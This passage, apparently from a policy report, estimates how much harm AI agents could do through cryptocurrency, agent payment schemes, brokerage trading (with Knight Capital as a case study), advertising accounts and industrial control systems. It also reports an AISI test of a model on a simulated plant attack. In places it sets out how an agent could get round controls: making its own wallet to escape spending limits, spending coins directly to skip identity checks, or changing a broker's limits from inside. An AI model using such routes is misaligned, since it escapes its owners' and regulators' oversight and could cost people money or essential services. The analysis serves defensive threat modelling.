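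Identity checks at exchanges matter when someone wants to turn coins into bank money. According to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that recovering more of the funds from the Binance theft depended on finding them at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them. But these checks can fail. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that accounts at Coinbase, a large American exchange, sent more than $700,000 to a Binance-hosted address that the US Treasury had tied to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. Both companies were supposed to know who their customers were. An agent may also be able to avoid the checks by spending its coins directly with a seller that accepts them.

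The journalists in that same investigation could follow the money from outside because anyone can read most blockchains, and the records don't disappear. Elliptic could track the Binance funds through thousands of wallets within days. But tracing can't stop a payment, and several of the services that the thieves used told the authorities that they had no way of blocking anyone. Tracing also identifies an address without showing whether an agent controls it. Even so, an agent has to spend its money on something, and if it rents servers, the trail leads to a cloud company that can turn them off.

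The claim that cryptocurrency creates "categorically new" harms is too strong for large thefts. In Manila, ordinary dollars became unrecoverable within a few days, while the stablecoin issuers froze at least $1 billion in cryptocurrency before the theft had finished. The argument is much stronger for small, steady sums. A program can create a wallet instantly without anyone's permission, whereas a bank would require proof of identity. An agent that earned just enough from trading or odd jobs online to rent a GPU for a small open-weight model might never harm anyone who would complain, in which case nobody would have a reason to freeze its money.

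Marino and Juels propose several safeguards, including spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and ways of switching off contracts that agents create. The first two are easy to implement and would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but an agent could avoid them by making its own wallet, since they only apply to wallets that the operator sets up. Marino and Juels therefore also recommend that developers test whether agents can learn to use cryptocurrency without being given any.

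### Paying with permission

Most agents that handle money in the near future will probably do so at their owners' request. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for this in April 2025. The customer registers a card, and the network gives the agent a token, which is a substitute card number tied to that agent. The customer verifies their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and can set conditions such as a maximum amount. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

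Google and more than 60 other companies followed in September 2025 with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which focuses on proof of consent. The customer uses a cryptographic key to sign records called "mandates". A customer who is present signs for the exact basket and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs the conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 when they go on sale. The seller and the card issuer can then check the purchase against the mandate.

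A pilot in India that year took a simpler approach. The country's payments corporation, working with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay, let customers reserve a sum for a particular merchant, and the agent could spend only from that sum. The reserved sum, *H* in the loss calculation, is the most the agent can lose, however badly it behaves.

Proof of consent protects the customer less than such a cap does. A signed mandate shows that the customer allowed a purchase of up to $200, which will help settle disputes over who should pay, but it doesn't show that the agent bought the right tickets. An agent with fifty valid $200 mandates can also spend $10,000, so a customer who wants a real ceiling needs a limit on total spending.

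Some payment schemes lack these built-in protections. Marino and Juels describe x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, with no card and potentially no account. This is convenient for buying a single article or a few seconds of computing, but any spending limit has to come from the agent's wallet. The card schemes also let buyers dispute a purchase, while x402 buyers can do so only if the seller offers a dispute procedure.

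Use was still small when the schemes began. In December 2025 Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to buy things by the end of 2026. Hundreds of supervised purchases show that the technology works, but they provide very little evidence about how often agents will overspend or how the limits will hold up against an agent that keeps looking for ways around them.

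Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to agents. European law requires customers to authenticate most electronic payments in two independent ways, which makes it hard for an agent to buy something when its owner is unavailable. In the United States, the rules that protect consumers from unauthorised transfers generally don't cover transfers by a person to whom the customer gave access, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The drafters had relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how the rule applies to software. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has addressed agents more directly. Under guidelines it proposed in November 2025, financial firms would list their uses of AI, including agents, and match their controls to how much harm each use could do and how heavily the firm relies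 on it. A payment agent with a $200 spending limit would then face very different controls from one that can instruct a correspondent bank, even if both ran on the same model.

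## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the limits that followed

A spending limit protects an account only if it constrains the software that commits the money. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an ordinary software fault. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the program placing the orders.

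### How an order reaches an exchange

Suppose someone uses a phone app to buy 50 shares. The broker's software checks that the customer can pay, then passes the order to a router, a program that chooses where to send it. A computer at an exchange matches it with somebody's offer to sell, usually in a small fraction of a second. No person approves the order. The router may split a large order into many small ones, since a single big order could push up the price.

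Members of the public can't connect directly to a stock exchange. The exchange takes orders from member brokers, carries out any valid order that arrives under a broker's identifier, and holds that broker responsible for paying. A program that controls a broker's order router can therefore commit all of the firm's money, whereas someone using a customer's account can normally spend only what the customer has or can borrow. A completed trade, like a final payment, is hard to undo.

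### Forty-five minutes at Knight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it was installing new code on the eight servers that ran its router. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

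That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested the function afterward. The new code reused the signal that had activated the old function.

When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders activated the old function. It sent small orders to fill them and kept sending more after they were filled. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

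Knight's staff had chances to catch the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails with an error message naming the old function, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind as trading surged.

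The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those as well. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the loss without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's responders had similar trouble in July 2026 deciding when to halt their tests.

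### What a cap or an earlier stop would have changed

The loss calculation, min(*r* × *T*, *H*) − *V*, fits this case well. Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, so *r* was about $10.2 million a minute. No hard limit applied to the router's total trading, so *H* did not cap the loss. The $460 million is Knight's final loss on the positions, so *V* is already subtracted.

The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of position. The table applies the same ratio to smaller positions. These figures are calculations, not SEC findings.

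| Case | Position when trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Stop after five minutes | about $740 million | about $51 million |
| Enforced cap of $100 million for the whole firm | $100 million | about $7 million |
| Enforced cap at the account's existing $2 million limit | $2 million | about $140,000 |

At the average rate, the position would have passed a $2 million cap in less than a second and a $100 million cap in about 41 seconds. Even a very alert person could not have stopped the trading before it passed the smaller cap.

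Knight's failed repair sped up the losses partway through, so the first five minutes may have cost less than $51 million. Smaller positions would also have been easier to sell without moving the price. But a $2 million cap might have stopped legitimate trading on ordinary days, because the account also held positions from other sources. A firm that keeps hitting a cap will probably raise it, so the $100 million example may be closer to what a busy broker could tolerate.

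A limit on the size of each order would have let nearly everything through, because the average trade was about 100 shares. Knight's control on order prices didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. Knight had no automatic stop based on the total.

### The rule that Knight broke

American law already required such a stop. The SEC had adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders of the wrong size or price and orders that look like duplicates.

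The rule covers trades that customers make under the broker's identifier as well as the broker's own trades. With limited exceptions, the broker alone must manage the controls directly, so a customer can't switch them off. The controls apply no matter who or what sent the order, but an AI agent working inside the broker might have permission to change them.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

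Knight agreed to pay $12 million, much less than its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Other firms, including its rival Getco, bailed Knight out, and Getco later merged with it.

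### Circuit breakers and the crash of 6 May 2010

Exchanges have their own hard limits, called circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Under rules in force since 2013, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism keeps each stock within a band around its recent average price and pauses its trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

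Regulators designed much of this after 6 May 2010, when losses spread between automated traders. An investment firm's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows the stock market. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, and the added volume made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large companies, fell by about 9% at its lowest point, mostly within minutes.

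A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return. The Dow recovered most of its fall that afternoon and closed about 3% down. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices moments earlier. Investors who had sold at bad but less extreme prices had to accept their losses.

Knight's trades, by contrast, barely moved the market as a whole, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts. A circuit breaker tied to an index therefore could not have helped. Some individual stocks did move sharply, including 37 whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Today's price bands would probably have paused trading in some of those stocks, but Knight's router could have kept losing money in the rest.

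Circuit breakers therefore protect the market better than they protect the firm that sends the bad orders. A broker needs its own cap, connected to the router and set at an amount it can afford to lose.

### Customers' agents in brokerage accounts

An AI agent no longer needs to take over a broker's system to trade shares. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to its platform. At the end of September it began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers built-in agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

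Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see the balances and transactions in all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in that one. Customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers must approve each trade by default, though they can tell an agent to trade without asking.

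Like the reserved sums in India's payment pilot, the separate account limits the loss to its balance, as long as the agent can only buy shares with the money in it. At first, agents could do little else, but the comparison site Finder says Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency. Options are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so if an agent can use them, it could lose more than the account holds.

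Robinhood accepts little responsibility for what the agents do. It says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them and warns that their trading may be hard to stop in real time. Robinhood (2026) also advertises the ability to disable an agent instantly, but the agent may do its damage before the customer uses it. Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Regardless of who is liable, a broker that passes an agent's order to an exchange still has to apply the market access checks.

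More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts made all of these transactions, each averaged about 200 a day, so the count may include requests for information as well as trades.

A customer's agent could empty the customer's account, but it could not cause a loss like Knight's. An agent could do that only if a trading firm put it in charge of the firm's order router or let it install the router's software.

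### Many agents moving together

Account limits don't stop many agents from making the same trade at once. In a hypothetical case, 150,000 agents with $1,000 each could together sell $150 million of a stock without any of them exceeding its limits. Knight's router added about that much to its unwanted positions every minute.

Central bankers call this herding. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could make prices swing more violently in a crisis. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's view that markets could come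 under strain even if each agent did what its owner intended.

The Bank of England's warnings have grown stronger as agents have improved. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that it saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude and could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups.

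These warnings are more about what could happen than about what agents do now. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter reported that in an October survey of British financial firms, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered much more than trading.

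American oversight is also catching up with products already on sale. Lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of agent trading after Robinhood launched its product (Finder, *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). In December the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, called on firms to tighten their AI controls (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

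Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything agents do, and has raised the possibility of new circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to identify their orders, and the Bank says firms still need ways to tell which system started a transaction and on whose behalf. A breaker triggered by prices would not need to identify them, but it acts only after prices have moved a long way.

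## Advertising platforms

An AI agent that controlled an advertising account could reach millions of people, but it would have only indirect influence over what they did next, because an advertisement, unlike a share order, works only if somebody sees it and reacts. The account's owner could lose the advertising budget, and people who believed a fraudulent ad could lose far more.

### How software sells an advertisement

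When someone opens Facebook, its owner, Meta, runs an automated auction that chooses, in a fraction of a second, which ads to place among the posts. Advertisers give instructions in advance, and software bids for them whenever a suitable person appears. The highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also factors in its estimate of how likely that person is to respond.

Suppose a shoe shop and a bank are bidding to show an ad to the same person. The shop offers $2 for a click, and the platform expects 1% of people like this viewer to click, so the offer is worth 2 cents each time the ad appears. The bank offers $5, but the platform expects only 0.3% to click, so the bank's offer is worth 1.5 cents and the shop wins. In many auctions the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which here is slightly more than $1.50 a click. Real auctions usually also take the quality of the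 ad into account.

An advertiser's account controls the audience, message, budget and timing of its ads. The audience can be every adult in a country or a list of existing customers that the advertiser uploads, and the platform can also look for people who resemble them. The advertiser can write the message or let the platform's AI produce versions of it. The budget caps spending per day or in total. Publishing, changing or stopping an ad usually takes one command, and often nobody at the platform looks at it.

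### Agents with advertising accounts

In 2026 the large platforms began giving agents this control openly. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Meta first let outside AI systems create and edit campaigns in customers' accounts on 29 April. In July, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) announced that any developer could connect an agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A connected agent can create, edit and delete campaigns and change the lists of people who will see them.

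Amazon Ads offers a similar connection, which can turn a single prompt into a campaign that needs only review and approval before launch. Google describes its MCP server as a way for agents to "analyze and retrieve campaign data", which covers reading data but not buying ads. But Google's ordinary advertising API has let software change campaigns for years, so a developer could use it to build a connection that lets an agent buy ads.

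Meta lets the account's owner set rules that the platform enforces. An owner can allow an agent to read performance data but not change budgets, or can require approval for its changes. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with tight rules and loosening them as trust grows. Such rules protect an account much better than an instruction in a prompt, as the Replit case showed. But software can now change the rules across many accounts at once. An advertising agency that uses this feature should keep the credential for changing the rules away from the agent they are meant to restrict.

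The budget caps what the advertiser can lose, as long as the agent can't raise it. It protects the public much less, because $5,000 of ads for a fake investment could cost the people who fall for it many times that.

### How much fraud gets through

Human fraudsters have tested the platforms' checks more thoroughly than any AI agent has. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents (the first article reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

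Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win an auction. If Meta had counted the shoe shop's offer above at half its value, for example, the shop would have had to pay more than $3 a click to beat the bank. Meta said that scam reports fell, and advertising revenue fell slightly, when it tested these "penalty bids".

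Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

The estimate may well be too high, but a tenth of it would still be $1.6 billion a year. The fall in user reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, since people may stop reporting scams if reporting them achieves nothing. Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

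As a small test, Horwitz also wrote ads asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, and ran them on Facebook and Instagram for a week in November 2025. Meta's systems began approving the ads within 20 minutes. More than 20,000 people saw them, and more than three dozen, about one in 500, got in touch. Horwitz told everyone who responded that it was a test. Horwitz bought the ads through agencies that resell Meta's advertising, so the test doesn't show how a direct customer would have fared.

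A fraud can work with one enquiry in 500 if each victim loses a lot. In March 2025, American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud that found victims through Facebook and Instagram ads. The ads led to chat groups where people posing as investment advisers persuaded victims to invest.

### A state-linked campaign

The best-known political case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 presidential election. Facebook found that the company had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between 2015 and 2017, and estimated that 10 million Americans saw at least one. Reuters notes that some of the advertisers posed as American activists while paying in rubles. Facebook could see these payments, but it did not make the ads public until the year after the election.

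The ads were a small part of the operation. Facebook estimated that the company's unpaid posts might have reached 126 million people. The company spent only about $46,000 of its advertising money before election day, while the Clinton and Trump campaigns together spent $81 million on Facebook. The case is good evidence that a foreign group could buy political ads under false names at the time, but very weak evidence that those ads changed many votes.

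### What political ads do to opinions

For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of some participants, chosen at random. Another group of Facebook users lost only the political ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. The researchers compared these groups with participants whose ads had not changed.

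The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included knowledge of politics, hostility to the other party, trust in the election, opinion of Donald Trump, turnout and vote choice.

This null result is more informative than many because the study was large enough to detect small effects. For example, Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect on political knowledge larger than 0.043 standard deviations. The gap in political knowledge between college graduates and other participants was 0.67 standard deviations, more than 15 times as large.

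Part of the explanation may be that most of the ads weren't trying to change anyone's mind. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw their own party's ads. Of the presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The study is weaker evidence of what would happen if someone aimed many persuasive ads at undecided voters. It also covered only people who agreed to take part, and only the final weeks of a bitter and heavily reported race. Ads might have more effect in an obscure contest or earlier in a campaign. Meta helped run the experiment, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

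Persuasive ads have small effects too. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, watching an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, for Democrats and Republicans, and early and late in the race. Participants watched the ads as part of a survey, whereas people scrolling through a feed may barely glance at them.

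A small average effect can still matter in a close election. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of Facebook advertising gained a candidate as many as 30 net votes, though their results are also consistent with no gain. They cite an earlier estimate that television ads cost about $170 a vote. At that price, Joe Biden's 2020 margin of 11,779 votes in Georgia would cost about $2 million. This calculation assumes that the last ad works as well as the first and that the other side doesn't respond, both of which are unlikely. An agent acting alone would also find it hard to get $2 million.

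### Why conversation is different

AI models persuade people more effectively in conversation than with a single written message. The largest study so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than a short written message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was about 52%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

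*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment run before the 2024 US election. Talking to a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for video ads.

These results don't transfer to an advertising account. A model in conversation can find out why someone disagrees and answer that objection, while everyone who sees an ad gets much the same message. The participants had also agreed to take part and typically spent several minutes talking to the model, whereas people see an ad for a moment while looking for something else.

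AI can cheaply produce many versions of an ad and test them. Meta's software suggested ten variants of Horwitz's ad and offered to put more money behind whichever did best. Testing variants should help an advertiser somewhat, especially one whose first attempt was poor. But in the 59 experiments, ads with quite different content had similar effects, which suggests that even the best version of a political ad would have a modest effect.

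### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns adopted AI-made ads quickly, but these remained a small share of ad spending. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) relays a count by the journalism institute Poynter, which put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) puts all advertising for the election cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3% of ad spending.

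By 11 October, the Wesleyan researchers had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% had no label disclosing it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some used AI only to replace stock footage. Others were more deceptive, such as an ad for the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered a fabricated monologue.

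The 70% figure describes this sample and may not hold for AI-made ads in general. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones, so the true share without a label could be higher. Relying on news reports creates the opposite bias, because an undisclosed deepfake is more likely to make the news.

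Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, worries less about any single ad than about voters who decide, "I'm not going to believe anything." The 2020 experiment found that political ads had no effect on trust in the election, but it came before convincing AI video was cheap, so it doesn't show whether ads with such video would reduce trust. The midterm figures count ads made with AI. People commissioned and paid for these ads, and the counts include no known case of an AI agent buying political ads on its own.

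### Which checks are mandatory

| Check | What it can do | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | Confirm who is behind an account | A few places, including Taiwan and Singapore |
| Payment trail | Link an ad to a card or bank account | Banks must identify their customers in most countries, but the rules aren't specific to advertising |
| Public ad archive | Let outsiders see who is advertising what | The European Union, for the largest platforms |
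| Review before publication | Stop a bad ad before anyone sees it | Generally left to the platform |
| Label on AI-made political ads | Tell viewers that a scene is not real | Many US states, but not the federal government |

Advertiser verification has the best evidence behind it. Reuters reported that in Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry claims that investment scam ads fell 96% over about a year. But the ministry was assessing its own policy, and by then Taiwan had also introduced large fines and its own AI system for scanning ads, so verification probably caused only part of the drop.

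When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, some of the harm also moved to other countries, because Meta's ad auction showed the same ads more often there. A rule that protects one country's residents can therefore slightly increase the harm elsewhere.

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta has verified the advertisers that bring in about 70% of its revenue. These figures aren't comparable, because a few large companies can account for much of Meta's revenue while most small advertisers remain unverified. Abuse comes mainly from small and new advertisers. A 2022 analysis by Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

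Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue (nearly $8 billion at 2024 revenue). Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. That is true, but Meta's own staff expected verification to reduce scams, so its limits are a weak argument against adopting it.

Political advertisers already face stricter checks. Since 2018, Meta has required an identity document and a confirmed US address from anyone placing political ads in the United States. In the European Union, Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in October 2025, when new transparency rules took effect. US rules on AI labels vary by state. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with some law on AI-generated media in political ads as of June 2026. The most common kind requires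 a label, while others prohibit certain deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) notes that no federal rule requires labels.

Ad archives help outsiders detect scams only if someone searches them and the platform doesn't first remove what those searches would find. After Japanese regulators began searching Meta's Ad Library for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how many remained. Internal documents described making such ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists.

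As with cloud computing, verification would mainly hinder an agent that was opening its own account. If a verified business had put the agent in charge of its advertising, the agent would already have an approved account and a working payment card. Investigators who traced the payments would find a real company that might not know what its agent was advertising. The platform's review might catch a bad ad, and so might a competitor or journalist reading the ad archive.

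## Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that run pumps, valves, circuit breakers and other physical equipment. Unlike an advertisement, a command to this equipment takes effect without anyone having to react to it. An agent in control of one of these systems could leave thousands of homes without power or heat, as human attackers have done. In four well-documented attacks since 2015, any customers who lost power or heating had it back within about two days, mainly because staff could run the equipment by hand and because switching a machine off doesn't usually break it.

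### From the office to the machine

Suppose a waterworks has to keep a tank on a hill topped up. A sensor in the tank measures the water level. A controller, a small, rugged computer near the pump, reads the sensor many times a second. It starts the pump when the level falls to two metres and stops it at four. It can keep doing this even if every other computer at the waterworks fails.

Supervisory software, often called SCADA, collects readings from many controllers and displays them in a control room, where an operator can start a distant pump or change the level at which it stops. Email and billing run on a separate office network, but that network usually has some connection to the control system because managers want to know how much water the plant is pumping.

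| Layer | At the waterworks | If this layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Email, billing and maintenance schedules | The plant can keep pumping |
| Supervisory software | Control-room screens and remote commands | Controllers carry on with their last settings, but operators can't see or change them from a distance |
| Controller | Starts and stops the pump | The pump may run when it shouldn't, or not at all |
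| Independent safety equipment | A float switch that cuts the pump's power | Nothing automatic prevents an overflow |
| Staff | An engineer with a key to the pump house | Nobody can take over by hand |

Suppose an agent with access to the supervisory software changes the stopping level from four metres to six, in a tank that is only five metres deep. The command is valid, so the controller accepts it, and the pump keeps running past four metres. At four and a half metres, the float switch cuts the power. The switch connects directly to the pump's electricity supply, so no software setting can override it. The agent's command therefore does no damage, and the loss calculation treats the switch as a hard limit.

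Even without the switch, operators would have time to notice the tank filling. If it has room for another 500 cubic metres, and the pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour more than customers use, it would take five hours to fill. Knight Capital's router, by contrast, took on $100 million of unwanted positions in about 41 seconds.

Many harmful commands just stop something. Opening a circuit breaker cuts off the electricity but doesn't damage the breaker or the power line, so closing the breaker restores power. This is much quicker than rebuilding thousands of erased laptops.

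The protections on industrial control systems can fail. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, destroyed an estimated 1,000 uranium-enrichment machines at a plant in Iran, which shows that software can cause lasting physical damage. Its makers apparently knew the plant in great detail. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the computers that ran its safety system. The plant shut down safely, but the intrusion showed that attackers can reach safety equipment that runs on software.

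### Four attacks, from Ukraine to Poland

People directed all four of these attacks. The Polish attack has three rows because it had quite different effects at different sites.

| Attack | Effect | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to about six hours | Crews restored power by hand, but the companies' operations stayed restricted for at least two months |
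| Lviv heating company, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in freezing weather | Almost two days | Engineers restored the heating |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | A valve opened fully and released extra water | About four hours | Staff closed the valve, and there was no reported damage |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | More than 30 sites lost remote control | Generation did not stop | Owners had damaged communication equipment to repair or replace |
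| Large Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | No effect on heating | None | Security software blocked the destructive program |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A turbine and a water treatment system stopped | A short outage | Operators responded quickly, and heating continued |

Customers can recover much sooner than the company that serves them. In Ukraine, crews travelled to substations and switched the power back on by hand, so most people lost electricity for only part of an evening. But a US government alert two months later said that all three power companies were still running under constraints. They were delivering electricity with less automation than usual.

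The Norwegian case shows why an alarming command may have little effect. The open valve released about 497 extra litres a second, or roughly 7.2 million litres over four hours. The riverbed below could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the extra water used about 2.5% of its capacity. An agent could hardly have done more with that valve than open it fully. The same command could have been dangerous at a dam with a smaller channel or people close to the water, so leverage depends on the surroundings as well as the control system.

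The attack on Poland came on 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency team, compares it to deliberate arson because its only purpose was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment that the local grid company used to communicate with the sites. The turbines and panels kept producing electricity because they did not need that connection.

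Of the four attacks, the one on the large heat and power plant probably came closest to causing a disaster. The plant supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The intruders had been inside its systems for a long time and had obtained privileged accounts, and security software stopped their program only when they tried to run it. Heating might have continued even if the program had run, since it targeted data rather than the boilers. But the plant still came much closer to losing service than the wind farms, which kept supplying electricity even though the attack on them succeeded.

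CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The report came out in August, more than seven months after the attack. The public record of these attacks is therefore incomplete. Companies have little reason to announce failed attacks, so the known cases may be more serious than average. But governments may also keep serious cases quiet while they investigate, which would have the opposite effect.

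### A simulated industrial plant

Cooling Tower, an exercise built by AISI, is the best public test of whether an AI agent could carry out such an attack alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI says experts build its exercises of this kind as simulated networks, with flaws arranged so that each stage leads to the next. The agent starts with access to the network, so the exercise does not test whether it could get in from outside.

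In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete the Cooling Tower exercise. The model got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so AISI could not conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

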